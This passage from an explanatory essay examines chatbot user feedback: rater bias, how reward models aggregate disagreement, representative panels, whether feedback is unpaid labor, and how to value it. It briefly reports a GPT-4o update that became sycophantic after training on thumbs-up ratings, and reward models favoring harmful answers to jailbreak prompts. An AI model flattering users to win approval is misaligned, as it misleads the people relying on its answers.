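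The company also has to decide whether to represent people or messages. If members of group A sent three times as many messages as members of group B, the same weights would produce 51%. That is the correct share of answers going to people who like length, but those people are still only 40% of users. To count every person equally, the company would also have to divide by the number of answers each person received.

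### Would paying people change who takes part?

The lack of pay may explain the skew. People who enjoy testing chatbots will rate answers for free, while others might want something in return. If so, paying raters should bring in the missing groups.

Payment changes who answers a survey, but the effect depends on how it is offered. *Evaluation of Offering an Electronic Gift Card and a Second Incentive* describes an online survey experiment in which some people were offered $5 at the start and others $2 at the start and $3 later. Splitting the money raised the response rate and reduced bias when the researchers offered cash, but not when they offered Amazon gift cards. Offering $2 and then $5 in cash attracted the largest share of people aged 18 to 49. Attracting younger people would help most surveys, but it would do little for a chatbot company whose feedback already comes mainly from them.

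Researchers can also use payment to measure how biased unpaid ratings are. Dutz and colleagues varied the payment at random, so the people offered more and those offered less were alike to begin with. If the two groups' average answers differ, the extra money probably brought in different people. They found substantial bias this way. They also used the random payments in a statistical model of who takes part, and its estimates were closer to the truth than those of existing methods.

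A chatbot company could run the same test by offering randomly chosen users a small credit for rating the next ten answers they receive. If the paid ratings favored shorter answers than the unpaid ones, the company would know that its usual raters prefer longer answers than its users in general do. It would have to watch for people who click anything to collect the credit, since their ratings would also change the results. No company appears to have published such an experiment, so the claim that unpaid feedback is skewed because it is unpaid remains untested.

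Paid annotators are not a representative group either. InstructGPT used only about 40, and larger pools are also skewed. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk to language models and rate them. They recruited on Prolific, where workers outside Britain and the United States are concentrated in Europe and North America. They set quotas by region to counteract this, but the sample still overrepresented white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

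Users and paid annotators have different weaknesses as sources of feedback. Millions of users can rate answers to their own questions, but a company often knows little about why some do and most don't. It knows who its annotators are and can require them to judge every answer, but there are few of them, and all of them want this kind of work at the pay offered. Paying participants allowed Kirk and colleagues to set quotas, which did more to balance the sample than the payment itself.

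Paying for ratings would probably produce more of them. But people who don't know the buttons exist wouldn't learn about them unless the company advertised the offer, and payment wouldn't reach those who don't use the product.

### What a single score does to disagreement

Even if every user rated every answer, the company would still have to combine their ratings. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the tastes of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations.

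| | One preference | The opposite preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Concise: 36.0% | Expansive: 49.9% | 14.1% |
| Level | For beginners: 24.1% | For experts: 59.8% | 16.1% |
| Tone | Casual and humorous: 4.9% | Serious and formal: 84.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | Clearly structured: 77.1% | Free-form: 9.1% | 13.8% |

An expansive answer suits half of these WildChat users and annoys more than a third, and a medium one might satisfy neither group. WildChat's users are not typical, and someone who asks for help with a report may seem to prefer formality in general, but neither problem easily explains the split over length. The row on tone also gives reason for caution about ratings. Few of these users seemed to want a casual, humorous chatbot, while training on heart reactions made Meta's model bubbly. The two products had different users, so the comparison is loose,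 but it shows that the tastes people express through hearts may differ greatly from those they express in ordinary requests.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model does with such disagreements. They call anything that affects a judgment but is invisible to the reward model hidden context. The judge's identity is one example. They proved that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. For an answer a, the Borda count is its average chance of winning:

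BC(a) = average over b of P(a beats b),

where b runs through the possible answers and P(a beats b) is the share of judges who prefer a.

The reason lies in how training fits the scores. It adjusts them until, for every answer a,

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a beats b).

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict, and the right side is the actual average from the judges' choices. Raising r(a) always raises the left side, so an answer that wins more often on average must end up with a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models don't fully meet any of these conditions, so they follow the rule only approximately.

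The rule can produce odd results. Suppose 100 people compare a short answer, a long answer, and a long answer with jokes. Sixty rank the short one first, then the long one, then the one with jokes. The other 40 rank the long one first, then the one with jokes, then the short one.

| | Against short | Against long | Against long with jokes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
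| Long | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Long with jokes | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The long answer gets the highest score because every judge prefers it to the one with jokes, even though 60% of the judges prefer the short answer to both. If the company had left out the version with jokes, the short answer would have won by 60 to 40.

Judges can exploit this. If 21 of the 60 who like short answers pretend to prefer the jokes to the plain long answer, the long answer's average falls to 59.5% and the short answer wins. Few people rating a chatbot's answers would think of this, but an organized group might.

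Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Including it gains an average of 1.2 points per user. But answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them 1.39 lower and the chatbot learns to leave the information out. Hearts and thumbs have the same defect, since a click from someone who is mildly pleased is recorded the same way as one from someone whose problem is solved.

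Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average strength of preferences from comparisons alone. They do not treat this simply as a flaw, because a system that gave more weight to strong preferences could favor fanatics. The usual method ranks answers correctly when hidden influences affect all of them in much the same way.

### Countries, groups and the answers on offer

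In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. They found that some models trained on human feedback leaned left and that people over 65 were among the groups whose views the models matched poorly. Companies have since replaced all of those models, so the results don't describe current ones.

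Kirk and colleagues asked whether different people would choose different models. Their participants were born in 75 countries and held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. The rankings differed between groups of participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the top ten models was nearly random, which is a reason to be wary of any model tuned to the preferences of 40 annotators.

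The team then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, women and non-binary people tended to get a model they liked less than the one a representative group would have picked. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole population was slightly higher than with a representative group, but people who weren't white were worse off. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have approved of that choice. No model came close to pleasing everyone. In the American sample, the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a person's favorite among the four on screen.

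Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. They agreed much more about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89, than about whether a model should share the user's values. Shared values averaged 54, with answers spread across the whole scale. Unrepresentative raters therefore probably distort a model's handling of religion, family or politics more than its grammar.

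Raters are also limited by the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) recruited 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read everyday requests and chose between answers that expressed different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

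If a chatbot offers a religious user two secular replies, the user can choose the better one, but that choice won't show that they wanted something else. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that stressed security over self-expression. Weighting can't correct this, because it can only multiply preferences that users had a chance to express. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

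### Letting people get different answers

Personalization, as in Meta's persona method, avoids some of this pooling of feedback, but it needs a user's history. New and occasional users get the default style, which comes from everyone else's pooled feedback. Preferences also change with the task. Jin and colleagues describe users who want every step in a math solution but only the main point in everyday advice.

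A simple setting for length and tone might work as well as an inferred persona, and users could see and change it. Personalizing values is harder, because a model that adapts to each person's moral and political views may become more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues also note that people sometimes want things that are bad for them or for others. Personalization is safest for style, where a user's preferences affect nobody else.

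Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping a record of the disagreement instead. Their reward model gives each answer a range of scores rather than one number. In one version, it estimates an average μ and a spread s, and the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ, like σ, turns any number into a probability. A large spread is a sign that people judge the answer very differently, so developers can look at it more closely or have the model avoid it.

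They tested this on data that mixed judgments about which answer was more helpful with judgments about which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. A version that scored each answer near the bottom of its range did so on only 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was two points lower. The experiment involved conflicting goals rather than conflicting groups of users, but the data didn't label the goal behind each judgment, just as it usually doesn't label the person who made it. This way of scoring would also give a low score to an answer that a minority needs and the majority dislikes, like the one about Pell Grants, because that answer would have a wide spread too.

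### Recruiting a representative panel

The most direct remedy is to choose the judges instead of waiting for volunteers. This need not cost much. Kirk and colleagues' 1,500 participants took 70 minutes on average, which at £9 an hour comes to about £15,750 in pay, before fees and the researchers' time. Zhang and colleagues later built Community Alignment, a collection of more than 233,000 comparisons by annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of about 2,500 sets of answers, so developers can see where people disagree.

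A balanced panel can still be unusual in ways that nobody measured, because the people who join have time to spare and don't mind answering questions. Even the samples that Kirk and colleagues bought as representative of Britain and the United States differed somewhat from recent census figures. Like other annotators, panel members have to guess what the user wanted.

Companies could use panels to check users' ratings rather than replace them. In the example of the two groups, a company that surveyed a random panel of 1,000 users would find that 40% like long answers, give or take 3 percentage points, if nearly everyone invited took part. It would see that the 66% in the ratings was too high, and could correct for the difference without knowing its cause.

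A company would also have to decide whether the panel should represent its users or the public. Sampling only users would suit the product as it is today, but it would leave out people who don't use chatbots and are still affected by them. About one in six of Kirk and colleagues' participants had never knowingly used a language model, and they rated answers too.

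## Is giving feedback a form of labor?

Researchers pay panel members by the hour to choose between a chatbot's answers, while users make the same choice for free. Notebookcheck's *You're training AI for free*, an opinion piece from July 2025, concludes that anyone who clicks a thumbs-up is doing "a mini version" of an annotator's job. The clicks are alike, but an activity that is a job for some people isn't necessarily a job for everyone who does it. Few people who play football on Sundays, for example, think of it as a job.

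### The free-labor debate

The debate took much of its vocabulary from *Free Labor*, an essay by the media theorist Tiziana Terranova published in 2000 and put online in 2003. She argued that the early internet depended on the free labor of people who built websites, modified software and maintained mailing lists. The labor was free in the sense that it was both unpaid and voluntary, and she called it "enjoyed and exploited".

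Terranova argued, as Marxists and feminists had before her, that labor is not the same as employment. If she is right, somebody can be working without a wage or contract. But she added that free labor is "not necessarily exploited labor", since many members of early online communities gave their time for the pleasure of the exchange.

According to *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (2015), a review of research on data and society, the Marxist theorist Christian Fuchs argued that sites such as Facebook exploit their users in the same way television exploits its viewers. A vice president at the consulting firm Gartner called Facebook's users "the largest unpaid workforce in history".

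Casilli (2024), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to AI. He compares users' contributions to housework and jobs that companies have passed on to customers, such as scanning groceries at a self-service checkout. Platforms call these users "participants" or "guests", which makes their work easy to overlook. *Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on how the public could gain power over technology companies, draws on the related view that data are a product of labor and not just "exhaust" from using a computer.

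In *User-generated content, free labour and the cultural industries* (2010), the media scholar David Hesmondhalgh shared the critics' interest in unpaid work but thought they used the word "exploitation" too loosely. He doubted that people who type comments about a television show belong in the same category as workers in Indonesian sweatshops.

Hesmondhalgh adopted a stricter definition of exploitation from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. It requires that one class owe its material welfare to the deprivation of another, exclude that class from productive resources such as property, and appropriate its labor. By this standard, AI companies don't exploit people who give feedback. OpenAI may gain from a user's complaint, but it doesn't need the user to be poor, and the user doesn't depend on complaining for a living.

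He also denied that a lack of pay is wrong in itself. The music and football industries benefit when young people practice instruments and volunteers coach teams, yet hardly anyone demands that they be paid. Feminists had a better case about housework because society expected women to do it and then penalized them for it in the job market. Unpaid internships are unjust partly because they exclude people who can't afford to work for nothing. Someone who objects to unpaid feedback therefore has to show what harm or unfairness it causes.

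### Five marks of labor

No definition settles every case, but several features make an activity look more like labor, including physical or mental effort, value to somebody else, and direction by another person, who decides what to do and when.

A fourth sign is that other people get paid for the same thing. The economist Margaret Reid proposed a similar test in 1934 to separate housework from leisure. Cooking is work because a household could hire a cook, but nobody can hire someone to enjoy a film for them. The last sign is that the activity benefits the person so little that they would normally do it only for pay.

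Direction by someone else, effort and the lack of a return are neither necessary nor sufficient for an activity to be work. A self-employed potter works without direction, and gardening as a hobby takes effort but isn't a job. A well-paid surgeon who loves operating is still working, so the lack of a return is a better guide to whether unpaid work is unfair than to whether it is work.

| | Effort | Direction by the company | Value to the company | Paid equivalent | Lack of a return |
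|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-second thumbs-up | Hardly any | None | Small | Yes, but annotators do more | Mostly |
| Long correction to finish one's own task | Considerable | None | Potentially large | Yes | No, the user may get a better answer |
| Accepting a code suggestion | A glance and a keystroke | Little | Small, but large in bulk | Only loosely | No, the programmer gets the code |
| Forced choice between two answers | Some | Yes | A preference pair | Yes, almost identical | Mostly |
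| Any of these from a paying subscriber | The same | The same | The same | The same | Stronger, because the subscriber has already paid |

A thumbs-up is the weakest example of feedback as labor. An annotator who clicks the same button has to follow guidelines and judge every answer, and may lose the contract for being careless. A user who clicks it is more like a diner who tells the waiter that the soup was good. Filling in the list of complaints that follows a thumbs-down takes slightly more effort, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes users who do so as performing "opaque slivers" of civic labor, because they can't see how their feedback reaches the designers.

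A million one-second clicks take about 278 hours, or almost seven full working weeks, but each user gives up only a second. The company receives something that would otherwise have taken many hours of paid work. Whether giving feedback looks like labor depends on whether one counts from the company's side or the user's.

Long corrections take the most effort. A lawyer who spends twenty minutes explaining to a chatbot why it has misread a clause is working, but for her client rather than for the company that runs the chatbot. She would have written the same explanation if the company had recorded nothing, though the company does get a useful copy of it. Her position resembles that of a customer who repairs a faulty washing machine and later finds that the manufacturer has copied the repair. The customer has no claim to wages, but she might reasonably feel that the manufacturer owes her something.

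A programmer who accepts a suggestion is in a similar position, though it takes much less effort. Accepting a suggestion is part of writing the program. Even the Microsoft employees whose data GitHub used were presumably paid to build software, not to accept suggestions. Many other programmers also earn a salary while they use a coding assistant, so their work is paid, although the company that learns from it may not be their employer.

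The forced choice comes closest to labor. The user needed only one answer, but the company produced a second and interrupted the user with a task that it also pays annotators to do. The user gets a little in return, because the second answer may be better. If the user can ignore the request and carry on, it is only an invitation. But if the chatbot won't continue until the user chooses, all five marks are present to some degree, even if the task takes only half a minute.

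Users do the same thing when they give feedback whether or not they subscribe, so a subscription doesn't determine whether feedback is labor. It does change what they get in return, because the monthly fee has already paid for the service and the company receives their data as well.

### The lawsuit over a second word

Google's reCAPTCHA had more of the features of labor than most chatbot feedback does. Websites use reCAPTCHA to keep out automated programs, and an older version sometimes showed users two distorted words. Google already knew the first word, which served as the security check. The second was a word from a scanned text that Google's software couldn't read. Google showed it to several people until their answers agreed, then used that answer in its transcription of the text. Casilli notes that later puzzles, in which people identify objects in pictures, have supplied training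 data for image recognition and self-driving cars.

In August 2014, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano of Massachusetts had to type two words to open a Gmail account. She sued Google the following January and sought to represent other users. She argued that Google had obtained free labor by hiding the commercial purpose of the second word. In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*, Corley (2016), a federal magistrate judge in northern California, dismissed the case and refused to let her revise the complaint.

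Most of the ruling concerned consumer law. Rojas-Lozano needed to show that the missing information mattered to her decision and that she had lost something as a result. She had not alleged that she would have refused to type the word if she had known its purpose, and her lawyer admitted that he had never asked her. Judge Corley thought it defied common sense that Rojas-Lozano would have given up a free email account over it. Corley also held that Google's profit was not the same as a loss to Rojas-Lozano, and that no reasonable consumer would expect to be paid for a few seconds of typing.

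Rojas-Lozano also cited a public policy that people should be paid for their work. Judge Corley found no specific law that applied this policy to someone who must type one word to use a free service, and the wage case that Rojas-Lozano relied on concerned employees. In deciding whether the practice was unfair, Corley counted the free Gmail account and the improvements to Google Books and Google Maps as benefits to users.

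The judge did not decide whether typing the second word was labor in the ordinary sense, or what a company owes people for longer tasks or for data from paying customers. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so there was no trial over what Google had told its users. One trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

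*Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes another part of the decision as puzzling. Judge Corley held that reCAPTCHA was neither a "good" nor a "service" under one of California's consumer laws, which seemed to leave some dealings between companies and customers outside the usual rules. The judge's point about trifling amounts of time has since weakened, at least for employees. In 2018, California's supreme court refused to let Starbucks disregard the few minutes that a supervisor regularly spent closing the store after clocking out.

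A chatbot user would face many of the same obstacles, and a claim of concealment would be harder to make because the companies mention training in their terms. Users who opted out of training might do better than Rojas-Lozano if they then clicked a thumbs-up without knowing that this released the whole conversation. They could plausibly say that they would not have clicked if they had known, but they would still have to show a loss.

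### The volunteers who filled in timecards

In the 1990s, the internet provider America Online (AOL) relied on volunteers called community leaders. They moderated chat rooms and answered other subscribers' questions in exchange for free or discounted access. By early 1999 there were about 15,000 of them, according to Terranova, who used them as one of her main examples.

That year, former volunteers sued AOL for back pay under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum-wage law. They said AOL ran the program like a workplace, with training, timecards, scheduled shifts, reports and minimum hours. AOL replied that volunteers were not employees. CJR's *AOL Settled with Unpaid “Volunteers” for $15 Million* (2011) reports that about 2,000 community leaders joined the case and that the court refused to dismiss it. AOL moved to settle in 2009, reportedly for $15 million.

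No court ruled that the community leaders were employees. The court's refusal to dismiss the case meant only that their claims could proceed, and the settlement didn't establish who was right. The Labor Department didn't resolve the question either, since it stayed out of the lawsuit. Still, the case showed that unpaid online work can lead to a serious wage claim if a company organizes it like a job.

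Under American law, whether someone is an employee depends much more on how the work is arranged than on what the company calls them. The factors CJR lists are the permanence of the relationship, the company's control over the work, and who profits from it. Overgaard and Kerlin (2021) studied court cases about volunteers and concluded that the person's role in the organization and any promise of compensation matter most, and that a commercial purpose alone is not enough to make someone an employee.

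Ordinary chatbot users have no shifts, quotas or supervisors, and nobody has promised to pay them. They are less like employees than like people who review restaurants on Yelp. California Workplace Law Blog's *Common sense prevails as court knocks out Yelp reviewers class action* (2015) describes how some of those reviewers sued for wages and lost in 2015, although Yelp had rewarded prolific writers with titles such as "elite". A wage claim over thumbs-up clicks would probably fail too. An AI company would take a greater legal risk if it recruited volunteer testers, required them to rate 200 answers a week, and gave them free subscriptions for as long as they met the target.

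### Is feedback only a by-product?

AI companies have a good case for treating feedback as a by-product of consumption. A supermarket learns from what its customers buy, but nobody considers shopping a job. The customers would have bought the same things anyway and lose nothing when the shop records the sales. Companies can also argue that a click is worthless until someone stores it, combines it with millions of others and trains a model on them. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) describes this as the usual corporate view, in which companies create the data by providing a service to willing users.

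One test of the argument is whether the user would have done the same thing if the company recorded nothing. The programmer would still have accepted the suggestion, and the lawyer would still have corrected the chatbot, so their feedback is a by-product. But nobody would compare two answers if the company wasn't going to record the choice, unless they wanted the better one for themselves. Comment windows and lists of complaints also exist mainly to collect feedback.

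Even a true by-product can belong to the person who made it. Sawmills, for example, sell their sawdust. The by-product argument weakens the case for calling feedback labor, since much feedback takes users no extra effort, but it doesn't establish that the company is entitled to all the value.

### Is free service a form of pay?

Defenders of the present arrangement can also argue that users receive a service in return for their feedback. Answering people with free accounts uses the company's computing power, and most of them would surely rather have the chatbot than a few cents for their clicks. Corley's ruling gave weight to the free Gmail account for much the same reason. *In Search of the Lost Paycheck* (Ross, 2016) describes a similar defense of the Huffington Post's unpaid bloggers, who received exposure for their writing. Chatbot users don't get exposure, since nobody sees who gave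 an answer a thumbs-up.

Free access to a chatbot may be a good deal, but it is not payment for feedback. Someone who never rates an answer usually gets the same service as someone who rates a hundred a day, and most people who opt out of training keep their access too. WildChat's users, by contrast, did get free access in exchange for sharing their conversations. Free access also can't compensate subscribers for feedback, because they already pay for the service.

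Payment in kind can strengthen the case that someone is an employee. In 1985, the US Supreme Court heard a case about a religious foundation whose members worked in its businesses for food, clothing and shelter instead of wages. The Court treated these benefits as wages in another form and held that the minimum-wage law applied, although the workers had objected to being paid. A company that defended itself by calling free access the user's pay would be conceding that the user had done something to be paid for.

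Compensation in the form of free access is also easy to cut. According to *AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages*, a 1999 news report, some of AOL's volunteers went on strike in 1996 after the company announced it would charge them $5 a month for access. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Will Sit Out AOL Case* adds that free access had seemed like enough compensation while going online was expensive, and that complaints began as prices fell. A chatbot company can likewise tighten the limits on free accounts at any time, however much its users have contributed.

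### Do better models repay the people who help?

People who give feedback may also benefit from the models it improves. Each person contributes a few seconds and gets a tool that has learned from millions of others, much as members of a mutual aid society each put in a little and can all draw on the fund. On this view, paying for every click would turn a shared effort into many tiny sales. Hesmondhalgh similarly worries that demands for wages can extend the market into activities that people value for their own sake. He also points out that volunteers may gain skills or the satisfaction of contributing to the common good.

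Cooper and Zafiroglu asked people why they typed comments and found that some do think of feedback this way. These users' goodwill deserves respect, and it is a reason not to call them dupes.

Chatbot users differ from members of a mutual aid society, who own the society and decide how to spend its fund. Users have no such say, and the company can raise the price of the model they helped to improve. Benefiting from a better product is also different from being paid to improve it. A carmaker's engineer may drive a safer car because of her own work, but she still expects a salary. The benefit isn't guaranteed either, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

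### Unpaid, hidden and exploited

Critics often use "unpaid," "hidden" and "exploited" together, but each describes a different problem. Work is unpaid if the person doing it receives neither money nor anything else in exchange. It is hidden if that person, or the public, doesn't know that it is happening or what it is for. It is exploited, in the everyday sense, if somebody takes unfair advantage of the person doing it. This sense is looser than the definition Hesmondhalgh borrowed, which requires one class to live off another's deprivation.

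Pay does not determine whether work is visible or exploitative. Open-source programmers often work without pay, but they work in public and many are proud of it. The contractors who review ChatGPT conversations are paid, but most users probably don't know they exist. Sweatshop workers are paid and still exploited, and Marx developed his theory of exploitation to explain what happened to paid workers.

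Chatbot feedback falls into several of these combinations. Someone who has read the terms and enjoys rating answers has little to complain about, despite being unpaid. A salaried programmer whose accepted suggestions train Copilot is paid but may not know about the training. The opted-out user whose thumbs-up released a private conversation has the strongest complaint, because the click was unpaid, its effect was hidden, and the company gained from the user's misunderstanding.

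Lack of pay and lack of disclosure need different remedies. If Google had paid everyone a cent for typing the second word in a reCAPTCHA, most of them still wouldn't have known what it was for. Google could have explained that in a line of text under the box, but the work would still have been unpaid.

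## What a user's feedback is worth

AI companies don't publish a value for their users' feedback, and choosing a price, such as a cent for each reCAPTCHA word, would be arbitrary. An outsider can instead estimate the value from what the company would pay annotators for similar judgments, how much the feedback improves the model, or how much extra revenue the better model brings in. These methods can give very different estimates for the same click.

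### What paid judgments cost

Lambert's textbook estimates that a single human preference judgment costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Simple comparisons can be cheaper. At the £9 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid on Prolific, a one-minute comparison costs 15 pence before fees. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train AI, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, a ten-minute review costs about $14, plus any fee Mercor charges.

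There is also a market for quick ratings by people who aren't annotators. VentureBeat reports that the startup Rapidata lets people using apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush skip an ad by rating AI output for a few seconds. Its founder, Jason Corkill, says that 50% to 60% choose the rating and that the company can collect 1.5 million ratings in an hour. An app usually earns a few cents at most from showing one ad, so a rating that replaces the ad probably costs about that much.

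Scale AI, which sells paid annotation, also collects unpaid votes. In 2025 it launched a ranking of AI models based on the choices of volunteers in more than 100 countries. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), a Scale product manager described participation as "voluntary and unpaid", with the perk of free access to models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

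A thumbs-up in a chatbot is a poor substitute for a $14 review, or even for a 15-pence comparison. A company can choose which answers its annotators see, require a judgment on each one, and check their work, but it has no such control over users' clicks.

Replacement cost also overstates the value of feedback the company would never have bought. Suppose a chatbot writes a billion answers a day and one in a thousand gets a heart, the rate at Meta. At a replacement cost of $1 each, a year's hearts would be worth $365 million. But Meta trained its classifier on only 100,000 hearts, which this chatbot would collect in less than three hours, so no company would pay $1 each for the rest of the year's hearts.

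### What feedback does for the model and for revenue

A more direct method is to train one model with the feedback and another without it, then compare them. Copilot provides roughly this kind of evidence, since its acceptance rates rose after GitHub trained it on Microsoft employees' data. GitHub infers that data from more varied programmers would help with more kinds of tasks, and has said it will also add data from its own employees.

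GitHub's inference is reasonable, but the size of the gain is uncertain. If outside programmers mostly write the same sort of code as Microsoft's staff, their data will largely repeat what Copilot has already learned. Their data could be worth more if they use different languages or tools. Nobody outside GitHub can calculate a value per user without figures from the company.

To put a price on an improvement, the company also has to know how it affects revenue. Suppose a coding assistant earns $500 million a year in subscriptions, and training on user data keeps enough subscribers to raise revenue by 1%. The data are then worth $5 million a year, or $2.50 for each of two million contributors. In practice, revenue also changes because of prices, competitors and other improvements to the model. The company could separate these effects by giving randomly chosen users a version trained without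 the data, but it would have to pay for a second training run. Cursor and Meta have run live comparisons of models trained on user reactions, but the companies reported changes in usage rather than spending.

Feedback can also have a negative value. OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update whose training rewarded responses that got a thumbs-up from users, yet estimating the value of those ratings from the cost of buying the same number would have given a positive figure.

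### Dividing the value among users

Even if a company knew what all its feedback was worth, it would still have to work out each person's share. Let V(S) be the value that feedback from a group of users S adds to the model, and let N be the group of all n users. The average value of a user's feedback is V(N) / n. The marginal value of user i's feedback is what the company would lose if only that user withdrew:

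V(N) − V(N without i).

For example, Ana and Ben both tell a chatbot that it mistranslates the same Portuguese idiom, and Chloe reports an error in a tax rule. Fixing the idiom is worth $60 to the company, and fixing the tax rule $40. One report is enough to fix either error, so the feedback is worth $100 in total. If Ana withdraws, the company still has Ben's report and loses nothing. Ana's marginal value is therefore zero, as is Ben's, while Chloe's is $40. The three marginal values add up to $40, which leaves $60 assigned to nobody.

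In 1953, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the whole amount. If the users arrived one at a time, each would get credit for whatever they added on arrival. A user's share is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | $60 | $0 | $40 |
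| Ben, Ana, Chloe | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $30 | $30 | $40 |

As a formula, user i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ V(S with i) − V(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of people in that group. The fraction is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For Ana, it is 1/3 when nobody has arrived before her and 1/6 when only Chloe has. She adds $60 in both cases and nothing once Ben is there, so her value is 60/3 + 60/6 = $30.

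Now suppose 1,000 people report the idiom. Each report has a Shapley value of 6 cents and a marginal value of zero, but the company would lose $60 if everyone withdrew theirs. A company can therefore truthfully tell any single user that losing their data would make almost no difference, even though it depends on the data of its users as a group.

Real ratings are noisier than these reports, so a second rating usually adds information, but the benefit of each further rating shrinks quickly. With 10,000 randomly sampled ratings, a company can estimate the share of users who like a feature to within about one percentage point. One more rating narrows that margin by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

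Some users' feedback is worth much more than the average. If only one person reports that a chatbot gives a dangerous dose for a rare medicine, that report has a high marginal value. Feedback from someone who writes in a language with few other users may also have a high marginal value. A flat payment per click would give these users the same amount as someone who clicked "like" on a soup recipe.

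Calculating the Shapley value exactly for 20 users would mean training more than a million models, one for each possible group of users, so researchers estimate it from a sample of arrival orders. The Shapley value can also reward users for creating fake accounts. If Ana reports the idiom again from a second account, each of the three accounts gets $20. Ana collects $40 and Ben's share falls from $30 to $20, although the company has learned nothing new.

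### When one person's data reveal another's

Ana's and Ben's reports overlap, but neither reveals anything private about the other person. Conversations with a chatbot often reveal private information about other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes markets in which a person who shares data also reveals information about others. It shows that this lowers the price of data, because people have less reason to protect information that others have already given away.

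Suppose Dora and Elif are sisters in a family with an inherited illness. If a company learned about either sister's health, she would lose $10 worth of privacy and the company would gain $8. Since the loss is greater than the gain, the three of them would be better off in total if the company learned nothing. But Dora's conversations also reveal 90% of what the company wants to know about Elif. The company can pay Dora $10 for her data, gain $8 from what it learns about her and $7.20 from what it learns about Elif, and make a profit of $5.20. Elif loses $9 worth of privacy and receives nothing, so the three of them are $3.80 worse off in total.

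If the company later wanted Elif's own conversations, she would accept little more than $1, because she has only $1 worth of privacy left to protect. Her low price doesn't mean she cares little about her privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that such data markets lead to too much sharing and that closing them can make people better off. They also find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

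This argument applies much more strongly to conversations than to ratings, because a thumbs-up on a recipe reveals little that anybody would pay to hide. The argument also depends on people minding what the company learns about them, and someone who doesn't mind loses nothing when a sister's data reveal it.

Data also differ from ordinary labor because they are not used up when a company trains on them. An annotator can spend an hour working for only one company, but any number of companies can train on the resulting ratings. Economists call such goods nonrival. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue that society may therefore gain when many firms use the same data, even after allowing for privacy. Companies may instead hoard data for fear that a competitor will use them to build something better. In a column about their research, Jones and Tonetti give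 the example of Tesla's driving data, which other carmakers could use to build safer cars and develop self-driving ones sooner.

The price one company offers for data can therefore be far below what the data are worth to everyone. GitHub, for instance, promises not to share Copilot users' data with outside AI developers. This protects users, but it also keeps competitors from training their assistants on the same corrections.

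Acemoglu and colleagues worry about too much data sharing, while Jones and Tonetti worry about too little, and both problems can affect the same data. For example, thousands of complaints about confusing medical explanations could help every developer, but the conversations around them reveal information about patients and their relatives. Feedback is also less reusable than a map or a textbook, because ratings of an old model's answers don't help much in training a new one. This is why Cursor keeps collecting new reactions.

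### Arena, a business built on unpaid votes

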